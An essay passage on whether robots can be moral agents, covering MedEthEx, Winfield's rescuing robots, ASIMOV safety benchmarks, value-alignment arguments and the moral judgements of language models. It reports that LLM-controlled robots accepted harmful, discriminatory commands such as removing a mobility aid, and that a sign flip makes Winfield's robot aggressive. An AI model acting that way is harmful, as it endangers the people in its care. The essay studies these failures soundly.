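The Andersons' medical programs instead use learning to find out how duties weigh against one another. MedEthEx advises on dilemmas in medical ethics, and EthEl applies the approach to the care of elderly people, including medicine reminders. Both rest on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one in a particular situation. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is stronger, so the Andersons have a learning program extract a principle from cases on which ethicists agree, and use that principle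 to rank the robot's options.

In an example with invented scores, each action gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each of three duties, and the experts say which action is right.

| Missed medicine | Action | Benefit her | Prevent harm | Respect her autonomy | Experts' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | Accept refusal | −1 | 0 | +1 | Accept |
| | Report | +1 | 0 | −1 | |
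| Mild painkiller | Accept refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 | Accept |
| | Report | +1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Heart drug | Accept refusal | −1 | −2 | +1 | Report |
| | Report | +1 | +2 | −1 | |

The learning program subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for reporting. In all three cases, reporting is 2 points better for benefit and 2 points worse for autonomy, so these duties can't explain why the experts' choices differ. The scores for preventing harm can, because reporting is better by 0 points for the vitamin, 2 for the painkiller and 4 for the heart drug. The program therefore looks for a threshold above 2 and no higher than 4. If it picks the midpoint, it learns to report a refusal when doing so is at least 3 points better at preventing harm.

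Now the woman refuses a different pill. Her physician has entered 2 as the greatest harm that missing it could cause, reached after eight hours. If the harm builds up steadily, then after *t* hours, accepting her refusal scores −t/4 on preventing harm and reporting it scores +t/4, a difference of t/2. The robot keeps reminding her until the difference reaches 3, at six hours, and then e-mails the physician.

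The experts' three verdicts are consistent with any deadline from just after four hours to eight. The robot's deadline is six hours because the program, not the experts, put the threshold in the middle. A further case with a difference of 3 would narrow this range if the experts agreed about it. Where experts disagree, the Andersons would not let the machine act alone.

The examples also leave out anything the designers did not think to vary. All three patients in the table are equally competent, so the program can't learn that confusion matters, and it would give a woman with delirium the same six hours. The designers could add cases of confused patients, but only if they had noticed the omission. The omission is easier to find with the hybrid method than with a neural network, because a nurse can read the rule "report when the harm difference reaches 3" and ask what happens if the patient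 is confused.

### Winfield's rescuing robots

Winfield's method has the robot predict what will happen before it moves. His robot runs a simulation of each action it could take, including where the others nearby are likely to go, and compares the results. If the simulation shows someone falling into a hole, the robot looks for a move that would prevent it. In a simplified form, it picks the action *a* with the highest

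S(a) = R(a) + w × H(a)

where R(a) is how well the robot itself does, H(a) is how well the others do, and *w* is the weight the robot gives them. With a large positive *w*, the robot will leave its own route to block somebody's path to the hole.

Winfield's robot could not always save everyone, and the formula shows why two simultaneous rescues are hard. If two people are equally far from the hole, going to either gets the same score. A robot that recalculates as they move may favor one person, then the other, and lose the time it needed to reach either. The Andersons' interviewers asked whether conflicting duties could trap a machine in such an endless loop. Michael Anderson answered that it could pick one when time runs out. This would end the hesitation and is probably what a sensible person would do, but chance would then decide who gets rescued.

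The formula also shows why Winfield and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst could make such a robot aggressive with only a small change to its code. A minus sign makes *w* negative, and the robot then uses its ability to foresee harm to find the action that leaves the others worst off, instead of using it to protect them.

### Robots with written constitutions

Since then, engineers have begun to run robots with large AI models trained on text and images. Such a model can take requests and rules in ordinary language, process images from the robot's cameras and plan what to do. A programmer who wants the robot to keep sharp objects away from children no longer has to define "sharp" or "child" in code, because the model has learned roughly what the words mean.

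Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this ability in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A robot constitution is a set of written rules for how the model controlling a robot should behave. The team developed a way to generate these rules automatically from real-world data, so that people would not have to think of every danger themselves. They also released the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of tests with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They started from real scenes and hospital injury reports, then used text- and image-generating models to produce more dangerous situations.

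The benchmark tests "semantic safety", which depends on what objects and actions mean. A robot with semantic safety should refuse to put bleach in a drinking glass, but ordinary collision avoidance would allow it because nothing collides.

A constitution of this kind is a hybrid. The rules are explicit, as in a top-down method, but they come from data, and a trained model interprets them. Programmers therefore don't have to define every term, but people can't see how the model applies the rules, which is the black-box problem that worries Michael Anderson. The choice of data also affects what the rules cover. Hospitals record burns and falls but not humiliations or broken confidences, so rules drawn from injury reports would give a robot a good deal of guidance on handling hot pans but very little on whether to report a missed pill.

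### How well the models follow the rules

Google DeepMind released a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on three kinds of task. In the first, the model judges the risk and severity of injuries in a described scene. In the second, it is given the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force the robot may use. In the third, it is shown videos in which a danger develops. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on a Google robot model, adds that ASIMOV-2.0 covers rare injuries better than its predecessor and uses AI-generated video.

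The results were poor on tasks that combined several demands. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every major model violated at least 30% of the constraints when a task involved the robot's limits, the physics and the images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which their makers have since replaced. Jindal and colleagues also found that performance differed between text and other kinds of input. They improved the results by training a model to reason about safety first, but they indicate that such systems do not yet meet the industrial standards for safety functions.

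Training a robot only on good examples does not make it safe. *HazardArena* (2026) tests robot models on pairs of scenes that require the same movement, which is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A pair might involve pouring water into a plant pot and onto a power strip. Models trained only on safe tasks became more skilful but no more careful, so they also got better at the dangerous versions, an effect the paper calls "hazard amplification". The researchers also tried remedies, including a separate model that checks actions as the robot works and extra training on examples of refusal.

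The newest systems add supervision of the robot's tools. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as an advance in whole-body control, dexterity and teamwork. A companion model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the work and passes each movement to a lower-level model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. They say it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, though this is the developer's own comparison.

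The release also included a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, judges whether a task is physically possible and asks a person when something is unclear. The last requirement is a step away from full autonomy, because the model must recognize when to refer a question to a person.

Moral decisions also depend on getting the facts right, which the new model does unevenly. Hansen and Xu tested whether it could tell from video how far along a task was, using five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the rival models they tested. It was much better at finding the moment a key event happened, with 91.3% accuracy. A medicine robot would need both abilities to tell whether a woman has swallowed her pill or has picked it up and put it down again.

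Nearly all these tests concern physical harm, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call the robots safe rather than moral. The robots fit Formosa and Ryan's definition better, since a robot that consults written rules represents them explicitly. But a robot could score highly on ASIMOV or stop at the right moment and still be unable to handle a competent patient's refusal, when the safest action may be wrong. Researchers have tested language models' moral judgement separately, mostly without robots.

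### What has left the laboratory

None of the works discussed here reports a robot that settled a moral conflict alone outside a laboratory or demonstration. MedEthEx only gives advice, Nao hands over to a person when the stakes are higher, and Ramanayake and Nallur's robot exists only in a simulation. The 48 systems surveyed by Tolmeijer and colleagues add little evidence of such robots, because the survey included systems described in enough detail to build, whether or not anyone had built them.

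The Google robots come closest to ordinary use. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google described the robots in its demonstration video as fully autonomous. It adds that Google had trained the model specifically for every task shown, and that consumer robots are not coming soon. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced another model in November, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

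In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind describes the feature that makes a robot stop for a passer-by as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also says that it has not tested its models on every make of robot. Outside developers can already use ER 2 in their own robots, and they will choose which decisions those robots can make without asking a person.

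## Whether the right values can be specified and learned

A robot that decides moral questions alone needs values supplied by its designers. The first doubt about feasibility is that nobody can supply them completely enough. Gaps in these values do little harm if the robot refers hard cases to a nurse, who can use her own judgment, but a fully autonomous artificial moral agent has to act on whatever values its designers gave it.

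Van Lier and colleagues divide the problem into four challenges drawn from earlier work on value alignment. Someone must have the authority to choose the values. That person or group must then decide which values to choose, and how many. People's values also change over time. Finally, engineers must encode the values or teach them to the machine, along with the background assumptions and exceptions that people take for granted. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is "both theoretically and practically impossible".

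### Who chooses the values

The people a robot affects cannot all help choose its values, so a smaller group has to choose for the rest. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) explain why this is hard even when everyone involved is sensible. They focus on reasonable disagreement, which arises between people whose moral views are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and respect for individual rights. For example, two experienced nurses might reasonably disagree about how long a competent patient can keep refusing a heart drug, in which case one of them will think the robot is wrong whatever it does.

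That nurse could still have a good reason to accept the robot's decision. She might have evidence that the robot is usually right, as a passenger has evidence that a pilot is. Or she might accept the procedure that produced the decision, as a voter accepts the result of an election her candidate lost. Schuster and Kilov think either reason would be enough, but they argue that current value alignment methods provide neither.

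The Andersons' MedEthEx shows the difficulty with relying on experts. It needs a definite verdict on every training case, so it can't learn from two trainers who disagree, and it predicts only what its own trainer would advise. Finding a better trainer would help only if people could recognise one. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but there is no comparable test for a disagreement between two trainers about ethics.

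Developers can instead collect judgements from a large number of ordinary people. Machine-learning researchers have defended this with the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

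Crowd workers can label clear photographs of faces, and a system can learn from those labels to identify the same people in blurred photographs, on which the workers disagree. By analogy, a system could learn from easy moral cases and then settle the hard ones. Schuster and Kilov deny that the method extends to moral controversies, and the analogy looks weak. A blurred photograph is a degraded version of a clear one, and there is a fact about whose face it shows. A moral case is often hard because two considerations conflict. Each settles many easy cases on its own, but more easy cases won't show which should take priority.

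Asking the public does not make the result legitimate either, because someone who labels examples for a company has not agreed to let the company's robot overrule her. Schuster and Kilov make the same objections to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, and to training a model on a written constitution.

In response to the argument from disagreement, Formosa and Ryan reply that people also disagree about ethics and make decisions anyway. They add that people agree about a good deal. Every plausible theory condemns killing for fun, and there is broad support for the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics, which cover the two areas where engineers have built the best-known early AMAs. A car about to crash has to act even if philosophers still disagree. Formosa and Ryan think that who should choose the car's ethical settings, whether users,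 manufacturers or regulators, is a question about how to build AMAs, not whether to build them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine needs universal agreement before it can act, since nurses act without it. But the comparison with people leaves out scale. When nurses disagree, a patient will meet one who waits and another who reports her, whereas a program running in ten thousand homes gives every patient the same contested answer. Schuster and Kilov give the example of cars that put their passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'. Some human drivers do this too, but once most cars do it, the risk to pedestrians is built into the transport system.

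Some evidence suggests that machines would narrow the range of moral answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. On a three-option version of the trolley problem, the people split three ways, while both models gave the same answer. Two models are a small sample, but a robot maker would probably use only one model.

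Uniformity isn't always a fault. Schuster and Kilov point out that whether someone gets a new kidney can now depend on who makes the decision, and few patients would defend that. Adjustable settings could restore some variety, though in a care home someone other than the person affected may choose them. The scale of these systems therefore means that a robot's values need stronger justification, but it doesn't show that no values could be justified well enough. Schuster and Kilov describe the problem as open.

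### Which values, and for how long

Whoever chooses the values must decide how many to include. Van Lier and colleagues observe that a short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. "Look after her wellbeing" is compatible with nearly anything the robot might do about the missed dose. If the designers add autonomy, privacy, honesty, her family's peace of mind and fairness to other patients, the list gives more guidance, but it also contains 15 pairs of values that could conflict and 720 possible orders of priority. The Andersons have already given reasons to think no fixed order is right.

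McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and complain that the hundreds of existing guidelines for AI too often describe values vaguely. In practice, developers do much of the interpreting for their own products, and they may reach different answers. Two companies could both promise robots that respect privacy, but one robot might show its medicine log to the woman's children while the other hid it from them.

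The right list may also change. Doctors once routinely hid a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and most would now think this wrong. A robot trained on those earlier doctors' judgments would still hide it. Charisi and colleagues note that if a machine reasons from explicit rules, its designers choose an ethical theory before anyone uses it, and the theory then stays the same. The designers can therefore check the machine thoroughly in advance. A robot that goes on learning can adapt as its users' values change, but the original checks no longer cover it. It may also be unable to distinguish moral progress from a bad habit. If the staff of an understaffed home begin to ignore refusals because they have no time to discuss them, the robot will detect only that practice has changed.

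A machine's values can change without anyone asking for it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas across versions and found that the newer version's advice was more utilitarian. It offers several possible explanations, including the developers' own ethical judgements and the possibility that rights are harder to encode than utilitarian calculations. It also warns that such advice could reinforce utilitarian leanings in the people who receive it, which would make it difficult to tell whether the machine was following their values or changing them. This supports McKinlay and colleagues' definition of value alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, which requires people to keep taking part.

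### Rules and practical wisdom

Charisi and colleagues write, "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." They argue that an algorithm has to specify every scenario and context in which an ethical decision could arise. People reinterpret an abstract guideline as the context changes, but programmers can implement it only in a reduced form with a single clear interpretation.

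Designers might give a robot the rule that it must respect a competent patient's refusal. If they add an exception for emergencies, they then need another for a patient who has signed a document refusing emergency treatment, and another for a patient whose family pressed her to sign it. Each exception is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but the list has no obvious end, and recognising pressure takes as much judgement as applying the original rule. A good nurse can handle these cases without a list because she understands what the rule is for.

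Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use Aristotle's ethics to argue that the machines Formosa and Ryan describe are not moral agents. They say such a machine can choose the means to a goal, but its algorithm fixes the goal. Even if the algorithm contains ethical rules, the machine is still only following an algorithm. They also reject the comparison between ethics and chess. Winning at chess is a goal outside the player and confined to the game, whereas the goal of ethics, on Aristotle's view, is to be a good person, which involves the whole of someone's life. Moral agency therefore requires good judgement in every domain, which Aristotle called practical wisdom.

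Much of this argument is about what a moral agent is, which is a separate question from whether a machine could make good decisions. But the claim about domains does raise a real difficulty for domain-specific AMAs in people's homes. A patient may refuse her pill because she is fasting for religious reasons, or because she has quarrelled with the daughter who collects the prescriptions, and a robot that knows only about medicine would misunderstand her. Sison and Redín's conclusion is still too strong to apply to every kind of decision, because a pharmacist can be a bad friend and father and give sound advice about doses.

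Part of the argument doesn't apply to systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to write the list of exceptions. A network trained on thousands of nurses' verdicts may respond to combinations of circumstances that no nurse could put into words. Sison and Redín could correctly reply that the network is still an algorithm and that its designers still chose its goal, which is to match the verdicts, but neither point shows that the network will choose badly. The more serious problem is that any set of examples is compatible with many ways of treating the next case. Nobody can read the network's rule, so people have to think of an exception before they can test for it.

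### Acting on uncertain values

Charisi and colleagues mention a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical choice is to kill people or bake them a cake. No person would hesitate, but a machine has no common sense unless someone gives it some, so its designers must work out which basic judgements it needs.

Uncertainty between two respectable moral theories is harder to remove. For example, one theory might put the woman's autonomy first and the other her welfare. One proposal is to treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The robot assigns each theory a credence, or probability of being correct. For each action, it multiplies each theory's score by its credence in that theory and adds the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

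| | Credence | Respect the refusal | Override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy theory | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Welfare theory | 0.4 | 0 | 12 |
| Expected score | | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The robot respects her refusal, because doing so has an expected score of 6 and overriding her has an expected score of 4.8. If every score in the welfare theory is doubled, overriding her scores 24 instead of 12. The theory still ranks every action as it did before, with the scores in the same proportions, but the expected score for overriding her is now 0.4 × 24 = 9.6, which beats 6. Any multiplier above 1.25 would reverse the decision. Neither theory fixes the scale, because neither defines how many of its own points are worth one of the other's.

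The designers could give both theories the same range, from 0 to 1. Respecting the refusal then scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.4. But when there are only two options, this method always favours the more credible theory, however much is at stake, so the robot would treat a missed heart drug like a missed vitamin. The designers could instead fix the range over a whole list of cases rather than one case at a time. The answer would then depend on the list, since adding one catastrophe would shrink the importance of everything else.

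Another option is to ignore the scores and follow whichever theory has the highest credence. This also disregards the stakes, and the choice can change when a theory is divided into versions. If the robot splits its credence of 0.6 equally between two versions of the autonomy theory, each gets 0.3, so the robot follows the welfare theory, which has 0.4, even though it is no less confident that it should respect the refusal.

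People have no agreed solution to this problem either. They often avoid it by waiting or by asking someone else, and a robot could likewise ask an on-call nurse when a result is close. A fully autonomous AMA has to choose, and its choice may depend on a scale that a programmer picked for convenience.

### Too many outcomes to compare

So far the robot has known what its actions would lead to. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation it would need to find out. The paper starts with a customer at a salad bar. If she rates each ingredient separately and takes the ones she likes, doubling the number of ingredients only doubles the time. But ingredients she likes separately, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may taste horrible together. To be certain of the best salad, she must consider every combination, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1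 combinations. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823, which would take her about 34 years at one a second.

Faster machines help less than one might expect, because each new ingredient doubles the work. A computer that assessed a billion salads a second would need about 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

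Actions combine in the same way. Suppose a care robot could do or leave undone 40 things in an evening, such as mentioning the pill, ringing the daughter or turning down the television. That makes more than a trillion combinations, even ignoring the order of the actions and how anyone might respond. A robot that scored each action separately would miss how the actions affect each other. A reminder may be harmless and a call to the daughter may be kind, but a reminder followed at once by the call may feel like a threat.

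Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows exponentially or faster as the problem gets bigger. Other problems can't be solved by any algorithm. Stenseke looks for both kinds of problem in three families of moral theory. A machine that judges actions by their consequences has to infer causes from probabilities and act in a changing, only partly observable world. A machine that follows rules has difficulty with very general rules, the logic of obligation, and other agents who adapt to what it does. A machine that learns virtues may need an impractical number of examples. Stenseke finds that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, especially for a machine that has to find the best answer, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

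Nurses can't compare a trillion combinations either. Stenseke accepts that the same limits may constrain human morality, so his result doesn't favour people over robots. His analysis also concerns worst cases, and many real decisions are easier. Still, the result undermines the hope that a fast enough machine could simply calculate the right action. Any robot must take shortcuts, such as considering only a few actions or looking only a little way ahead. A programmer might limit the robot's forecasts to 24 hours just to save processing time, but the robot would then ignore any resentment that builds up over a month.

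### How much the impossibility matters

Van Lier and colleagues claim that full alignment is impossible. If full alignment means satisfying everyone's values, they are right when those values contradict each other, but no nurse, hospital or law can do that either. If it means alignment with one agreed set of values, the claim is doubtful, because the four challenges show only that such alignment is difficult. Van Lier and colleagues themselves write that the people who choose the values *might* not represent every view and that engineers *might* not manage to teach the values in full. A robot with three options and one patient could conceivably avoid all four challenges.

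They are writing, however, about robots that keep learning in settings nobody can fully anticipate. Such a robot will meet so many situations that some failures are almost certain. The practical part of their conclusion, that incidents of misalignment will keep occurring, is therefore well founded for open settings but less so for narrow ones.

Van Lier and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on impossibility, which is that even a closely aligned robot may occasionally do something intolerable. A robot that made 20 moral choices a day and got 99.9% of them right would still make about seven mistakes a year. It would hardly matter if these were all unnecessary reminders, but it would matter if one of them was ignoring a stroke. Van Lier and colleagues therefore propose aiming for "acceptable misalignment" rather than the greatest possible alignment. The risk that remains after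 every reasonable precaution must be limited, there must be a public justification for imposing it on the people who bear it, and the assessment must stay open to revision. They compare this to building a playground. No design will stop children from falling, but a designer can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft, and can reconsider the materials when hotter summers start to make the equipment burn children's hands.

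This proposal is more favorable to robots than the word "impossible" suggests, but it is hard to combine with full autonomy. Van Lier and colleagues want humans to remain able to intervene effectively, by shutting the robot down or returning it to a safe state. Someone must therefore be able to notice a mistake and intervene, but a fully autonomous AMA by definition works without such a person.

### What language models have learned

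Machines have learned more about morality than one would expect from the argument from rules. Delphi, an early system built to answer moral questions, responds to a phrase such as "lying to a friend" with a verdict such as "it's wrong". Its developers took a language model trained on a vast amount of internet text and trained it further on crowdsourced moral judgements. Schuster and Kilov, who object to the method, acknowledge that Delphi's judgements were more plausible and consistent than those of other systems of its generation.

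General-purpose models soon did well without such specialised training. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The raters preferred GPT-4's evaluations to the human-written ones. However, the human writers were university students, and the test used only ten pairs of answers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the preference to the model's writing style.

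Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, first found that people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of other members of the public. They then compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist, by asking 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, which described the study before its publication, reports that participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance.

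These results count against the view that a machine could never produce sensible moral advice. But they measure what readers think of the advice, not whether it is right or what happens to people who take it. If moral expertise is as hard to recognise as Schuster and Kilov believe, 900 members of the public may not be able to recognise it. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended treating such studies with scepticism.

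Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, looked for errors that readers of a single answer would not notice. They compared models with people in three studies. In the first, 285 people and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to acting. The second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so they would reverse their advice if someone asked the same question the other way round. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases in the models' responses to everyday dilemmas. The human participants showed neither, according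 to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

Both biases would matter in a medicine robot. Suppose its software prompts a language model with "Should I report the missed dose?" and the model answers no. It might also have answered no to "Should I keep the missed dose to myself?" What happens to the woman would then depend on how a programmer had phrased the question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's choice. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models don't stand. This applies to favourable findings as much as unfavourable ones.

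### Moral competence

Most of these studies test performance, meaning whether a model's answers are acceptable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts this with moral competence, the capacity to give acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. It takes the distinction from a 2026 paper by Haas and colleagues, who describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues identify. A moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so one good answer doesn't show which one it will take next time.

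Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have mostly tested whether models share human values and have neglected whether they can apply moral norms in context. A model might treat patients' autonomy as important and still misjudge whether a particular mumbled refusal is valid. Kierans and colleagues find too little reliable data on how norms apply to cases, too little testing of models' reasoning steps, and too little attention to whether models identify the morally relevant features of a situation.

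There is some encouraging evidence that models can notice morally relevant features. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant material to descriptions of situations and asked eight models to list the features that mattered. The additions changed how many features the models listed, but had much less effect on the moral content of the lists. This suggests that the models' grasp of a situation may be more stable than their verdicts, which Oh and Demberg could change with a new label. However, the models worked from written descriptions, so someone had already chosen which details to include.

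*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* is more pessimistic. It argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, and proposes testing for those prerequisites before deciding which values to give the agents. That order makes sense for a robot that will act alone, because if its judgements are inconsistent, even a perfect list of values won't make its conduct predictable.

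### From good answers to good conduct

A reader can ignore a columnist's bad advice. Advice from a language model also usually goes to a person who can ignore it, and who has already noticed the moral question, decided which facts to include and put the question into words. A robot acting alone has to do all of this itself.

The evidence from robotics is less favourable than the evidence from advice columns. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024) tested language models as robot controllers, sometimes giving them personal information such as someone's gender, nationality or religion. One command was to take away a user's mobility aid, such as crutches or a wheelchair. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, all the models tended to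 discriminate and failed important safety checks, and each accepted at least one command that might have seriously harmed someone. Hundt said robots cannot yet reliably refuse or redirect harmful commands.

The study first appeared in June 2024, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. One approved command per model also doesn't show how often a robot would go wrong in ordinary use. But if asked, most of these models would probably have answered that it is wrong to take away a disabled person's wheelchair. A model can therefore give the accepted answer to a direct question and still approve the act when it comes as one instruction among many.

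Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, reports that Hundt and colleagues want AI systems to undergo regular risk assessments before they control real robots. Developers could also get better evidence without giving a robot full autonomy. A medicine robot could record what it would have done each time the woman refused her medicine, while a nurse made the real decision. Independent nurses could later compare the two decisions without knowing which was the robot's. This would test the robot on real cases rather than ones simplified for an experiment. It would not show how the robot would do without the nurse, who would have talked to the woman each time and so given the robot information it used.

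## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Even if a medicine robot did well in such a comparison, and the independent nurses thought its decisions as good as an excellent colleague's, many philosophers would still deny that it was a moral agent. They think a robot that does the right thing deserves no more praise than a recording that reproduces every note a cellist plays.

In this dispute, "moral agent" means more than machine ethicists usually mean by it. It refers roughly to Moor's full ethical agent, which acts for moral reasons and can be responsible for what it does. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) points out that philosophers also use the term for anything that has moral obligations, deserves praise and blame, or handles moral matters competently. A robot might handle moral matters competently without deserving blame, so an argument that nobody can sensibly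 blame a robot doesn't show that it will decide badly.

### Consciousness

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, starts with two capacities that philosophers generally require of a moral agent. One is free choice. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he has not freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Neither capacity explicitly mentions consciousness. Himma's argument for consciousness depends on accountability:

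1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour.
2. Holding something accountable means responding to it with praise, blame, reward or punishment.
3. These responses are rational only towards a being that can feel such things as pride and shame.
4. Therefore, a moral agent must be conscious.

The third premise is the weakest. We often blame people to make them feel ashamed, but we also do it to insist on a standard, to warn others and to demand compensation. People blame companies for all these reasons, though a company, unlike a robot, has employees who can feel ashamed. Semler accepts that praise meant to please a robot would be pointless if the robot couldn't be pleased, but thinks the robot could still deserve it. Semler's example is a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but experiences nothing. The zombie has harmed someone, knows this was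 wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no reason why its lack of feeling should excuse it. Someone who agrees with Himma probably won't be persuaded, because they already think shame is part of what makes a person responsible.

Semler also argues more generally that a moral agent needs four capacities and that each could exist without consciousness. The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Neither believing that Switzerland is a country nor wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard feels like anything. The second is having moral concepts. A robot could not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. The third is responding to moral reasons, which means noticing them, weighing them and acting differently when they change. The fourth is understanding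 why an action is wrong. Semler follows the philosopher Alison Hills in treating this as a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why the action is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case.

The people in Semler's examples are all conscious, which is a problem for his argument. A man can understand why the treatment of women at work matters, but he has presumably been humiliated himself. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler admits that nothing that exists now has moral understanding without consciousness, so his argument is partly speculative. But it does show that anyone who thinks moral agents must be conscious needs to explain which capacity depends on consciousness and why.

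Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One objection he considers is that we may reasonably think we do know that other people are conscious. Another is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. For example, goldsmiths could recognise gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Gudmunsen replies by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish.

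This answers the first objection better than the second. We can be confident that a bee is not a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious, but only because it plainly lacks moral concepts. Gudmunsen needs a non-human that people competently judge to *be* a moral agent while unsure whether it is conscious, and there is no uncontroversial example.

Himma's view doesn't rule out a machine being a moral agent. If he is right, the machine would have to be conscious, and philosophers disagree about what consciousness is and how anyone could detect it in a machine.

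### Biology

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey argued in 2017 that morality has a biological basis. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces human morality to the way social mammals evolved to care for themselves, then for their young, and then for others. A robot has no living body to look after and no offspring, so it has no basis for developing this concern. Sharkey concludes that robots are not moral agents.

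The argument from biology rests on a weak, unstated premise that whatever produced morality in mammals is necessary for morality in anything. Aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds evolved. Sharkey's defenders could answer that flying only requires staying in the air, whereas being moral may require caring about someone. A simulated storm doesn't get anybody wet, and simulated concern may likewise not be concern. The argument then depends on whether caring has to be felt, which is again the question about consciousness.

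Torrance makes this connection explicit in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, in what he calls the Organic view. On this view, computer-controlled robots lack certain key properties of living organisms and are therefore unlikely to be sentient, however intelligent they become. The view concerns machines based on current computing, so it does not rule out sentience in other kinds of machine. Even John Searle, who denied that running a program could be enough for understanding, accepted that a manufactured nervous system sufficiently like ours could think.

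DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, keeps part of the biological account but does not require a moral agent to be alive. She argues that it needs a body, an ability to learn, empathy and an orientation towards the good. Her version of empathy is one a robot might manage, such as recognising that others have needs of their own and reading distress from their posture and tone of voice. The robot would also have to tell people from objects, such as a toddler from a magazine rack, before trying to help. DeBaets thinks such a machine could probably be built, though none in 2014 came close to combining all four features. Her account is useful to engineers because they can test for each of these abilities. Anyone who thinks empathy means sharing a feeling will object that she describes only its outward signs.

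### Acting for the right reasons

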